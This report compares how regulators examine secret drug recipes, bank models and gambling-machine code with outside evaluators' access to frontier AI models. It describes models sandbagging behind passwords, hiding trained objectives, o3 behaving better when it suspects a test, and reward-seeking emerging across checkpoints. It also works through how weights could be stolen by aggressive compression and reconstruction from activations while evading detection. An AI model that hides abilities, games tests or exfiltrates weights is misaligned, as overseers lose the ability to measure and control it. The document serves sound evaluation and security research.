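# How regulators have examined proprietary systems they cannot copy, and lessons for access to AI models

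## How regulators examine systems that their owners keep secret

Regulators examine many products and firms that contain secrets. A drug company guards its manufacturing process, a slot-machine maker guards the program that decides who wins, and a bank guards its customers' accounts and its methods of pricing risk. The difficulty is much the same each time, because the examiner has to see enough of the system to judge it, while the owner fears that whoever sees it will copy it or pass it on.

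The companies that build the most capable AI models now raise the same difficulty, because they keep the inside of their models secret and outside evaluators mostly work without seeing it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reported that companies often let evaluators only query a model and read its answers, tell them little about how it was built, and give them days rather than weeks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that companies that give more access usually do so through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.

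### Medicines, banks and gambling machines

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a new drug. The U.S. Code's *New drugs* section requires the applicant to submit a full list of the drug's components, a full statement of its composition, and a full description of the methods, facilities, and controls used to manufacture it. The FDA may also ask for samples, and its inspectors visit factories to check that they follow the submitted description.

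Bank supervisors examine a whole firm. Under the U.S. Code's *Appointment of examiners; examination of member banks, State banks, and trust companies*, an examiner may make "a thorough examination of all the affairs of the bank". Examiners also look at the bank's "models", in an older sense of the word. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into estimates, and it excludes generative AI from its scope. Secrecy can limit what the bank itself knows, because a bank that buys a model from a vendor may never receive the code, data or methodology. The Federal Reserve still considers it sound practice for the bank to understand the model's design and compare its outputs with actual outcomes.

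Gambling regulators examine gaming machines. Under the Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Regulation 14* (2026), a casino may not offer a gaming device for play until the state has approved it or ordered a field test. The state's laboratory may call in up to two working models, dismantle them and destroy electronic components in the process. Nevada also registers private laboratories to inspect and certify devices, and other jurisdictions also rely on private laboratories.

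Regulators in these fields use four basic arrangements. In a visit, inspectors examine the system at the owner's site and then leave. In a residence, examiners work inside the firm for long periods. For example, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, keeps a "continuous, on-site presence" at institutions with over $500 billion in assets, according to its *Large and Global Financial Institutions*. In a laboratory arrangement, the owner sends the system to an approved test body. In a deposit, often called escrow, the owner leaves a copy with a third party, who may release it only on agreed conditions.

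### Regulators often do hold a copy

Makers of medicines and gambling machines mostly have to hand over their secrets, not just let a regulator look at them. Drug companies give the FDA the recipe as part of their application, and the Code of Federal Regulations requires them to describe the method of synthesis and purification. Slot-machine makers hand over source code, the human-readable form of a program. The Virginia Administrative Code's *Slot machines* section requires them to give an independent laboratory the source code of every program that has no commercial use outside a slot machine. Gaming Laboratories International (GLI), a large private test company, lists "complete source code" among the things a manufacturer must submit with new software. Ontario's regulator, the AGCO, also asks for an independent review of the source code of new control programs in its *Gaming Device Control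 Programs*.

Once a company gives a regulator its secrets, they are protected mainly by law. Under the Trade Secrets Act, part of the U.S. Code, federal staff who disclose a company's trade secrets face a fine, up to a year in prison, and removal from their post. FDA rules also bar public disclosure of trade secrets, and the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) defines the term broadly, to include any commercially valuable plan, formula, process or device used in making goods. The Nevada Revised Statutes likewise make confidential what the state's gambling regulator learns from manufacturers about making gaming devices.

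In *Why Protecting Confidential Information is Key to the FDA's "Gold Standard"*, the FDA's chief operating officer, Barclay Butler, writes that the agency holds one of the world's most sensitive stores of intellectual property, and that companies are willing to share it because the agency keeps it confidential. His account is good evidence of the legal duty to protect this information but weak evidence of how well that duty works, because he is describing his own agency and gives no count of leaks.

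The law sometimes lets a regulator read in full what a company keeps secret from its business partners. According to the FDA's *Drug Master Files (DMFs)* page, a company that supplies an ingredient to drug makers can submit its confidential manufacturing details to the FDA in a drug master file. A customer then refers to the file in its own application, and the FDA reviews the contents without showing them to the customer.

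These fields offer different precedents for access to AI models. In much of bank supervision, examiners come to the firm and work without a copy of the system. In medicines and gambling, the regulator or laboratory gets a copy, and the owner relies on the threat of punishment to deter leaks.

### What an AI model consists of

A modern AI model is a very long calculation. A language model, for instance, turns text into numbers, passes them through many layers of multiplication and addition, and produces a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights. The developer sets them through training, which adjusts them automatically over an enormous number of examples until the outputs are good. After training, the weights are stored in files, and anyone who copies those files can run the model.

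Activations are the intermediate values that the model computes as it turns an input into an output. Unlike the weights, they change with every input. Gradients measure how much the output would change if an input or a weight changed slightly.

A toy example makes the three easier to tell apart. Suppose one unit of a model receives two inputs, 6 and 1, and has two weights, 0.5 and −2. It multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results:

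0.5 × 6 + (−2) × 1 = 1

The 1 is an activation. If the first weight goes up by 0.01, the result goes up by 0.06, so the gradient with respect to that weight is 6. If instead the first input goes up by 0.01, the result goes up by 0.005, so the gradient with respect to that input is 0.5, which is the first weight itself. Nobody can read off the weights of a real model this easily, because real models stack many layers with more complicated steps between them, but the example shows why an owner might hesitate to share gradients freely.

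Training uses gradients to determine whether to raise or lower each weight. Fine-tuning continues that training on a finished model, with new examples. Evaluators use fine-tuning to bring out abilities that a model has but does not ordinarily show.

### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

Evaluators sort their access to a model into three broad levels.

| Level | What the evaluator can do |
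|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and read outputs, and nothing more |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal values, such as output probabilities or selected activations |
| White-box | Use weights, activations and gradients in tests, and fine-tune the model, with or without the ability to copy the weights |

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "de facto white-box" for an arrangement in which the evaluator can run any process on the model but cannot copy its weights. In the paper's comparison, this access permits every testing technique that unrestricted access does, including fine-tuning and attacks guided by gradients. The only difference is that an evaluator with unrestricted access can also copy the weights.

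If that is right, evaluators could in principle have full use of the internals without the owner allowing any copies. But the comparison is based on the input each technique needs, and a real facility could still be too slow or awkward for some tests.

Casper and colleagues also describe "outside-the-box" access, which means access to information about the model, such as documentation, code, training data and the company's internal test results. An evaluator can have a lot of this information and no access to the model's internals, or the reverse.

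Papers define these terms differently. Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box, and reserve white-box for evaluators who can also change the formula that scores the model's errors during fine-tuning. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which deals with investigations after something has gone wrong, uses grey-box for access to server logs, the standing instructions given to the model and records of the tools it used, but not to the model's internals. An evaluator whose contract promises "grey-box access" could therefore expect activations and receive logs instead. It is safer for the contract to list the permitted operations, such as reading specified activations, computing gradients and fine-tuning on data of the evaluator's choosing.

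### Why weights are a harder case

Stolen drug recipes and slot-machine code are worth less than they seem, because the profitable use of either happens in public, at a place that regulators already watch. A thief with a drug recipe still needs a factory and, to sell the drug lawfully in the United States, an approved application, which must describe that factory to the FDA. In Nevada, only a licensed manufacturer may apply for approval of a new gambling device, and in Virginia, a casino may not buy or lease a slot machine that lacks a laboratory's certificate and the state's written approval.

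This protection is incomplete, because an illicit factory can follow a recipe, and a cheat who studies leaked code might find a way to beat machines already in casinos. Still, a regulator can act against the machines, and the manufacturer can change the program.

Running copied weights does not require a factory or a casino, only enough chips, which a thief can rent. Someone who runs them privately never has to deal with a regulator. The owner cannot recall the weights or alter the copy by changing the original model, and the copy can itself be copied at almost no cost. Whoever holds the copy also avoids the owner's filters and monitoring, and can fine-tune the model to stop refusing dangerous requests.

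Giving the regulator a copy and punishing anyone who leaks it protects drug recipes, but this method is poorly suited to AI models. Punishment may deter an evaluator with a career to lose, but it does little against an intruder who breaks into the evaluator's computers, and it cannot undo a leak. A leaked drug recipe mostly harms its owner, whereas a leaked dangerous model can hurt people who had no part in the arrangement. The case for making sure the evaluator never holds a copy is therefore much stronger for AI models than it was for drug recipes.

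That case is about the weights. It does not extend automatically to everything else an AI company would rather keep to itself.

### Four things an owner may want to protect

An examination can put at least four different things at risk, though companies tend to group them together as "security" or "intellectual property." A measure that protects one may not protect another.

The **weights** would be the most serious loss, for the reasons above. Someone could steal the files, but Charnock and colleagues also cite research in which outsiders reconstructed parts of a model from its outputs, and they judge that access to activations and gradients makes this easier. They add that owners can lower the risk by having evaluators test on site or work through an interface while the weights stay on the company's servers.

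A model's **architecture** is the design of its calculation, including how many layers it has, how wide each one is and how they connect. A rival who learns the architecture gets a hint about how to build a model, but not the model itself. An outsider can sometimes work out a model's size and other details of its design from the log-probabilities it returns (the logarithms of its output probabilities). This requires only grey-box access, so securing the weights does not by itself keep the architecture secret.

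**Training methods** include the make-up of the training data, how the company filters it, the recipe for generating artificial data, and safety training techniques. They leak mostly through documents and conversation. Charnock and colleagues warn that detailed disclosure could let competitors replicate a company's methods, and that evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to the next. Limits on outgoing data can't stop people from remembering what they read, so older, legal protections fit much better here, such as confidentiality agreements, limits on who sees which document, and perhaps restrictions on working for a rival soon afterwards.

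**Unwelcome findings.** An evaluator may discover that a model helps with something dangerous, or that its safeguards fail. The owner then has two reasons to want silence. The details of the failure would help attackers, which is a good reason to withhold those details, at least until the company has fixed the problem. The finding is also embarrassing, which does not justify withholding it. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that draw on non-public information, and that outsiders reading public results can rarely tell whether someone has softened or withheld a negative finding.

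In practice the four get confused, sometimes deliberately. An owner worried about what an evaluator might find can refuse access by citing the risk that the weights will be stolen, which is a more respectable concern. Casper and colleagues record that Google, lobbying over the European Union's AI Act in 2021, maintained that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as auditing inputs and outputs. They call the claim unsubstantiated, though it may have been sincere. An evaluator who meets a restriction can reasonably ask which of the four it protects and whether a narrower restriction would be enough. Protecting the weights may justify a ban on carrying data out of the room, but it cannot justify a veto over the final report.

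Drug law distinguishes fairly sharply between a drug's recipe and its test results. The FDA keeps the recipe confidential, but the section of the U.S. Code that requires companies to submit it also requires full reports of the investigations into whether the drug is safe and effective. A company cannot withhold unfavorable trial results from the regulator on the ground that its chemistry is a trade secret.

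## What white-box testing requires and what it finds

Some white-box tests only require reading numbers from one layer of the model, while others require changing its weights. Whoever arranges an examination should therefore start by listing the tests, because they determine which parts of the model the evaluator needs to access.

The case for letting outsiders run such tests goes back largely to Casper and colleagues, who argued in 2024 that querying a model is a poor way to find its rare failures. An evaluator can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, because there are far more possible prompts of 20 tokens (words or word fragments) than particles in the known universe (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025, *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*). The evaluator has to guess which prompts matter, so finding no failures may only mean that the guesses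 were bad. Casper and colleagues also warned that a developer who knows the tests can fix the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

Since then, researchers have tested the argument by hiding abilities or habits in models and checking which methods find them. Fine-tuning has done very well in these experiments, while methods that read or alter activations have been much less consistent.

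### Six tests and what each one touches

A gradient-guided attack searches automatically for an input that makes the model misbehave. The evaluator picks a target, such as the model starting its answer to a dangerous question with "Sure". The attack adds arbitrary text to the question and uses gradients to estimate which changes to that text would most raise the probability of the target. It tries the most promising changes, keeps the best one and repeats. An evaluator who sees only output probabilities can run a cruder version of the same search. The full attack needs gradients, but they can stay on the owner's server because the evaluator needs only the text that worked.

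A probe is a small classifier that reads activations. At any given layer, the model's activations for a token form a long list of numbers, a₁ to aₙ. A linear probe multiplies each by a weight of its own and adds up the results:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

The evaluator fits the probe's weights using examples. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, told models to play an honest or a dishonest character making statements about the world, recorded the activations, and fitted a probe to tell the two cases apart. They then ran the probe while the models answered test questions, where a high score would suggest deception. Using a probe requires read access to activations at the chosen layers, but not to the model's weights. The owner's server could even compute the score and return only that.

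Steering changes activations during a run. The evaluator takes pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as honest and dishonest replies, and subtracts the activations for one from the activations for the other. The difference is a list of numbers, v, that ideally stands for honesty and little else. While the model answers a new question, the evaluator adds some multiple of v to its activations:

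steered activations = a + s × v

Here, s sets the strength. The evaluator must be able to change activations as well as read them, but again does not need a copy of the weights.

A single activation rarely has a clear meaning, because models spread each concept over many activations. A sparse autoencoder addresses this problem. It is a second, smaller network that rewrites a list of activations as a sum of a few "features" drawn from a large stock. Researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it, so one might represent AI regulation and another programming errors. Using an existing autoencoder only requires reading activations. Training a new one takes a lot of activations and time, which is why Taylor and colleagues did not attempt it during their timed exercise. An evaluator with a few weeks should probably ask whether the company already has one.

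In fine-tuning, the evaluator supplies examples of a task done well. If a model that used to fail the task succeeds after training on one or two examples, it probably already had the ability. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, but the evaluator can do it without seeing them, by uploading examples to the owner's server and then querying the altered model. AI companies already offer this kind of fine-tuning to customers. Charnock and colleagues ask for an "unfiltered" version for evaluators, in which the company does not restrict the training data.

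Finally, an evaluator can compare checkpoints, the copies of a model that a company saves during training. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues for this. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, worries about "scheming", in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. A model might show signs of scheming partway through training and later learn to hide them, so testing only the final version could miss them. The evaluator asks each checkpoint the same questions and reads the answers and the raw chain of thought, the working text a model writes before it answers. This does not require access to the model's internals. The developer could instead run a fixed set of tests and send back the transcripts, but the evaluator could not follow up on anything odd.

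Apollo Research says it is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to spot during training, but comparing checkpoints has revealed a related pattern. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run and taught each that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. Later versions followed the grader's wishes more. In September 2026, Apollo Research went further and argued that tests of final checkpoints could not have caught some recent incidents because the problems arose much earlier in development.

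None of the six tests requires the evaluator to hold the weights, but almost all the published evidence comes from people who did, because they worked on open models that anyone can download. Charnock and colleagues reported in January 2026 that outside evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access on a closed model. The same tests should work on an owner's server, but results from open models don't show how slow or awkward running them there would be.

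### Fine-tuning recovers what prompts cannot

Che and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that testing with inside access finds more than testing without it. They started with Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and applied eight "unlearning" methods, which try to remove particular knowledge from a model and leave the rest intact. The knowledge to be removed was biology that could help someone cause harm. They saved several versions from each method and added one public model, for a total of 65 models. They then tried to bring the knowledge back with eleven attacks, five that changed only the input and six that tampered with activations or weights.

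The original model answered 70% of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology correctly. The method that best combined forgetting with general usefulness lowered the score to 26%, about the same as guessing. The best input attack raised the score only to 28%, so an evaluator with black-box access would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The best tampering attack raised the score to 66%.

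On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best input attack. No fine-tuning attack used more than 16 training steps or 128 examples. One unlearning method mostly resisted fine-tuning, but the resulting models could barely write fluent text.

New knowledge gained from fine-tuning on biology papers seems unlikely to explain much of the result. A single training step on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods, and a model can hardly learn a field from scratch in one step.

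A more serious objection is that the test may be too harsh for a closed model, since ordinary users cannot tamper with its weights. Che and colleagues reply that tampering gives a cautious estimate of what some future prompt might achieve. They checked this against a secret input attack from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. Fine-tuning matched or beat that attack on 60 of the 65 models. Adding tampering results to input results also modestly improved predictions of the worst input attack, raising the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83.

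A high score after fine-tuning therefore shows that the knowledge is still in the model, but not that anyone can get at it with prompts. In the example above, the score after fine-tuning was 38 points higher than the score with prompts alone. How much this gap matters depends on the threat. If thieves might steal the model or customers might fine-tune it, the higher score is the right one to plan around.

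All 65 models were derived from the same small model, so the results may not hold for larger ones. *TamperBench* (2026) has since combined many tampering attacks and defences in one toolkit with standard measures of harm and ability, which should make it easier to repeat such comparisons on other models.

### Looking for models that hide their abilities

Unlearning is done by a developer, but a model might also sandbag, which means underperforming on tests while keeping its full ability for other occasions. In late 2025, Taylor and colleagues, most of them at AISI, ran a contest to test whether evaluators could detect this.

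A "red team" prepared five models. Two were sandbagging, which means they performed badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a hidden password. The password let the organisers confirm that the ability was there. The other three models were honest. The red team gave two of these strange habits, such as piling up double negatives or switching languages mid-answer, to make false alarms more likely. The third was a weak model that the red team had padded to look like a large one. A "blue team" then had to say which models were sandbagging, and on which tests.

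In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours. It could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, but could not fine-tune the models. It classified one model out of five correctly, which is worse than chance. It suspected all three honest models and declared only one model, Cedar, fit to deploy. But Cedar was a sandbagger that the red team had trained to imitate the output probabilities of a weaker model, so its mistakes looked exactly like honest ones.

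Probes gave Cedar raised deception scores across many tests, but the blue team did not trust the scores enough to act on them. The team had reason to be cautious, since double negatives also set off the probes in an honest model, and the probes failed on the other sandbagger, Oak. Nobody had a good way to show that the scores measured deception and not a quirk of style.

In the second phase, the blue team had 80 more person-hours and was allowed to fine-tune the models. When it trained models on a single correct answer to a test question, Cedar's scores rose sharply. The team confidently identified Cedar as sandbagging and cleared one honest model. It also wrongly cleared Oak, which it had suspected earlier, because fine-tuning on other tasks had not improved Oak's score on computer-hacking challenges, the only test on which Oak was sandbagging. In total, the team judged two of the five models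 correctly.

Later analysis showed that one demonstration of a hacking challenge would have raised Oak's score on those challenges by about 35 percentage points, but the blue team had run out of time to set that up. Fine-tuning therefore has to use examples of the specific task being tested, and the evaluator needs enough time to prepare them for every dangerous ability on the list.

Fine-tuning also raised the scores of honest models. One gained 10 points on a hard science test, and the weak model that the blue team used as a trusted reference gained 10 points on a reasoning test. The size of the gain also did not show how much a model had been hiding, since the password raised Oak's score by only 13 points. Taylor and colleagues conclude that sandbagging may be easier to remove than to detect. The score after fine-tuning may be enough for an evaluator who only wants to know what a model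 can do, but accusing a model of concealment, or its developer of building it in, requires better evidence.

Several other methods that depend on inside access had little or unclear benefit. Adding random noise to the weights, which sometimes disrupts sandbagging, raised scores by around 9% on sandbagged tests and 4% on others, too small a difference to rely on. Training models to stop refusing requests did not improve any model's results. After the contest, the researchers tried sparse autoencoders on Cedar and Oak and found some suspicious features, including one for acknowledging potentially incorrect information, but they could not agree whether these features would have helped.

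The contest had only one blue team. Models that sandbag without being deliberately trained to might resist fine-tuning better than password-locked ones. The rules also barred the red team from training its models against probes. A dishonest developer could do this, so an evaluator who relies on probes has good reason not to reveal them in advance.

### When black-box tools did better

Testers can also use white-box access to look for hidden objectives. In a 2025 game by Marks and colleagues, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, four teams with different access investigated a model that its makers had trained to exploit flaws in how its graders scored it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four found the hidden objective. The team that failed could only query the model and, unlike the others, could not search the training data, so the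 game doesn't show how much access to the weights helped.

Sheshadri and colleagues then ran a much larger comparison. They built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours between them, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained the models not to disclose these behaviours. An AI agent, instead of human teams, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended every attempt with ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and the researchers counted the attempt as a success if any guess was right.

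| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat plus steering towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat plus automated prefilling (the tool supplies the first words of the model's reply) | 51.6% |
| Chat plus automated user sampling (the model writes the user's next message) | 53.2% |
| Chat plus automated text completion (the model continues raw text outside the chat format) | 58.0% |

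The three best tools were all black-box tools in which a second model wrote many varied prompts and returned the results in bulk. Steering models towards honesty made investigations worse, because the steered models admitted to faults they did not have and the agent then investigated those faults. White-box tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average on the models that were easiest to investigate, but did slightly worse than ordinary chat on the models trained most thoroughly against confession.

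The agent is partly to blame. In one case a sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of programming contests, which were directly relevant to the model's hidden habit of hardcoding answers to tests, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model far less capable than today's best systems, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to use their tools better.

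That probably doesn't explain the whole result. Researchers had planted these behaviours through narrow fine-tuning, which tends to leave readable traces in a model's activations, so white-box tools may even have had an advantage.

A better explanation for the difference from the sandbagging contest is that most of these habits show up in the text when someone asks the right question, so a tool that tries many questions will often find them. But Cedar's text looked innocent however the blue team prompted it. Inside access seems worthwhile mainly in cases like Cedar, where the outputs don't reveal the problem, and it doesn't justify cutting the time for ordinary prompting.

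The winning "black-box" tools also worked only if the evaluator could choose how a reply begins or drop the chat format, which ordinary users often cannot do. A company can allow both without exposing the model's internals, and a contract should mention them.

### Evaluation awareness

Black-box testing relies on the model behaving in tests as it would in use. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell the two apart and adjust its behaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real tasks, recognises 80% of tests, and never misbehaves in a test it recognises. The evaluator will see misbehaviour in only 2% of tests, and running thousands more of the same kind will not bring the figure closer to 10%.

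Models now recognise tests, and sometimes say so in their chain of thought. Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, reports rates of 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for experimental models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025). Because these figures come from different models, they are better evidence that the rate is rising than of how fast. Some models also searched for files with names like "grader.py" during tests.

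A model's ability to recognise a test matters more if it changes how the model behaves. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which Apollo and OpenAI checked for this effect in o3 by editing its reasoning as it worked. When they removed passages in which o3 speculated that it was in a test, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. So o3 behaved better when it thought it was being tested. The experiment did not touch activations, but it required permission to rewrite the model's chain of thought, which standard black-box access does not include.

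Reading a model's chain of thought reveals that it suspects it is being tested only if it writes that suspicion down. Anthropic looked for unwritten suspicions in its Mythos Preview model using probes and a tool that turns activations into words. It found signs of evaluation awareness in 6.5% of cases, compared with 0.8% in the written reasoning. The exact figure is somewhat uncertain because probes misfired easily in the sandbagging contest, but an eightfold gap is hard to dismiss.

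Steering can partly correct for a model's awareness that it is being tested. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals for "this is a test" in Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, some forms of misbehaviour became somewhat more common. Apollo Research wants companies that steer models this way in their own tests to let outside evaluators do the same. It also wants evaluators to assume that awareness is always present and always affects black-box results. Apollo Research earns its income from evaluations, and the data do not fully support that assumption. Still, a low measured rate of awareness is only weak evidence that awareness is rare, because a model may be good at not revealing it.

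Evaluation awareness strengthens Casper and colleagues' case for white-box access. In 2024 the main worry was that evaluators would fail to think of the prompt that would reveal a problem. A model that recognises it is being tested can hide the problem even when evaluators use that prompt.

### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues proposed a scale of three access levels, AL1 to AL3, that companies and evaluators can use to negotiate access. Each level combines access to the model with information about it and time to test it.

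| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries before release, checkpoints, versions without safety training, chain of thought, filters on or off | Unfiltered fine-tuning, log-probabilities, control over sampling, responses of safety filters | Activations, gradients, fine-tuning with the evaluator's own scoring formula, direct access to safety filters |
| Information | Standing instructions, topics in the training data, safety measures in place | Detailed methods of the company's own tests | Breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports |
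| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

Charnock and colleagues match the levels to terms in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which asks companies to give evaluators "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. In their reading, AL1 corresponds to "best practice", AL2 to "the state of the art" and AL3 to "more innovative" methods, though they acknowledge that others could interpret the code differently. In practice, access has often fallen short even of AL1. For example, outside evaluators had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

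AL2 looks worthwhile on the evidence so far. It includes fine-tuning, the method with the best results against both unlearning and sandbagging, and Charnock and colleagues think companies could offer it today without much added security risk. But it leaves out activations, even though the same paper lists some activations under grey-box access. An evaluator with AL2 can therefore fine-tune the model but can't probe or steer it, and has little defence against evaluation awareness that doesn't appear in the model's text.

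Other papers classify access differently. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) classifies sparse autoencoders, steering and even gradient analysis as grey-box. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) defines white-box access broadly enough to include training data and development documents.

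The table below therefore lists the operations the owner must permit for each test. All of them can run on the owner's machines.

| Test | Least the owner must allow | Level in Charnock and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Send inputs and read outputs | AL1 |
| Comparing checkpoints | Query several saved versions and read their chain of thought | AL1 |
| Attacks guided by output probabilities | See log-probabilities | AL2 |
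| Fine-tuning to bring out hidden abilities | Upload any training examples and query the altered model | AL2 |
| Probes | Read activations, or receive probe scores, at chosen layers | AL3 |
| Sparse autoencoders | Read activations; to train a new one, process them in very large numbers | AL3 |
| Steering | Read activations and change them during a run | AL3 |
| Gradient-guided attacks | Compute gradients with respect to the input | AL3 |

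## What could leak during an examination

If the tests run on the owner's machines, the risk to the weights depends mainly on what an evaluator can take away from those machines. The owner and evaluator can estimate that risk with simple arithmetic before they choose an arrangement.

### How long copying the weights would take

The first thing to work out is how big the model is. Each weight counts as one parameter, so:

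size of weights = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A model with a trillion parameters at one byte each takes up about 1 terabyte (TB), or 1,000 gigabytes (GB). This is a realistic size, since RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, estimated in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that the weights of leading models already took up terabytes.

Suppose the owner sets an egress limit, a cap on how much data can leave the protected network each day. Then:

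time to copy = size ÷ egress limit

Copying the model at 1 GB a day would take 1,000 days, but a thief would shorten this by compressing the weights first. A thief can compress them further than a company would, because a company needs the compressed model to run quickly, while a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with more training. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested this on a small open model, Qwen2-1.5B, in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*. They compressed it to 1.15 bits per parameter (a byte is 8 bits) and repaired it with about 0.01% as much text as its original training had used. Its accuracy on a broad knowledge test fell by only 1.6%. Random weights given the same repair training scored no better than guessing, so the knowledge must have survived in the compressed copy.

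Brown and colleagues also estimate the thief's chance of escaping notice. If monitoring has the same chance p of catching the theft each day, a thief who needs T days succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T. Here is what both formulas give for the trillion-parameter model, with a limit of 1 GB a day and an assumed 1% daily chance of detection:

| Form of the copy | Size | Time to copy | Chance of finishing unnoticed |
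|---|---|---|---|
| 1 byte per parameter | 1,000 GB | 1,000 days | 0.004% |
| 1.15 bits per parameter | 144 GB | 144 days | 24% |
| 0.1 bits per parameter | 12.5 GB | 12.5 days | 88% |

The last row is speculative. Brown and colleagues suggest that 0.1 bits might be enough for Llama 3 70B because the compressed weights stayed close to the originals, but closeness is weaker evidence than restoring the model and testing it. They also found that larger models seem easier to compress, so an owner would be unwise to rely on the first row.

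Capping the total data an evaluation team can take out over the whole engagement is safer than setting only a daily limit. A team allowed 100 megabytes (MB) a day for 20 working days could take out at most 2 GB, which is less than a sixth of the smallest copy in the table but enough for roughly 300 million words of transcripts. The cap should apply to the team as a whole, because a thief with ten accounts could otherwise take ten times as much. The cap would not stop someone from copying data onto a drive plugged into the server, so physical access needs its own controls.

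### Activations take up more space than the weights

Evaluators who use probes or sparse autoencoders may want to record activations and analyse them at their own office. The size of such a recording is:

size of activations = tokens × layers × width × bytes per value

The width is the number of activations in each layer for each token. For a million tokens, 100 layers, a width of 16,384 and two bytes per value:

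1,000,000 × 100 × 16,384 × 2 bytes ≈ 3.3 TB

That is more than three times the size of the weights, for about ten novels' worth of text. Under the 100 MB limit, the team could take out full activations for only 30 tokens a day, about one sentence. Activations from a single layer take up less space, but a million tokens' worth still come to 33 GB.

The evaluator therefore has to do the analysis on the owner's machines and take out only the results. This restriction is manageable because the results can be much smaller than the activations. For example, a linear probe turns each token's 16,384 activations into one score. At two bytes per score, the scores for a million tokens take up 2 MB.

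### How activations reveal weights

Anyone with enough activations can work out the weights, so an owner who exempts activations from the limit risks leaking the weights.

The toy unit described earlier had weights of 0.5 and −2. Suppose an evaluator does not know this but has recorded two runs. Inputs of 6 and 1 gave 1, and inputs of 2 and 1 gave −1. If the unknown weights are a and b, then:

6a + b = 1
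2a + b = −1

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 4a = 2, so a is 0.5 and b is −2.

The same method works on a full linear layer, which multiplies a list of inputs x by a matrix of weights W to give a list of outputs y. The evaluator puts the recorded inputs side by side in a matrix X and the outputs in a matrix Y. Then:

Y = WX, so W = YX⁻¹

This needs as many input-output pairs as the input has dimensions, and no input can be a weighted sum of the others. For a width of 16,384, that is 16,384 tokens, and the million-token recording holds 61 times as many. Real data would give a less exact answer, because computers round activations and some inputs are nearly weighted sums of others.

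Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Probes Suffice*, proved a general version for simple layered networks. An outsider who sees the activations at every layer needs one more input than the network's greatest width. If the outsider sees only the final outputs, the guarantee requires about two inputs for every parameter. For a network with a billion parameters and a width of 16,384, that is 16,385 inputs instead of about two billion. The proof assumes a smooth, reversible function between layers. A matching result covers attention, the part of a language model that relates words to each other, but leaves out the other parts, so neither result covers a complete language model.

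Recordings of real models also tend to be harder for a thief to use. The equations above need the input and output of each matrix, but each layer contains several matrices with nonlinear steps between them, and researchers often save only one list of activations per layer.

The method doesn't get around a limit on total data either. A square matrix of width 16,384 has 268 million weights, and solving for it takes at least 268 million output values, so the thief has to take out about as much data as the matrix contains. The danger comes from leaving activations out of the limit or relying on a filter that looks only for weight files.

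Gradients need the same treatment, as the toy example showed. *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026), a more realistic example, tried to recover the parameters of deep networks. It described the result as "assisted extraction" because several steps used gradients and hidden activations that an ordinary user would not see but a white-box evaluator could.

### Stealing one layer through a public interface

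Outsiders have already recovered part of a commercial model without inside access. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) attacked OpenAI models, with the company's permission, through the interface that paying customers used.

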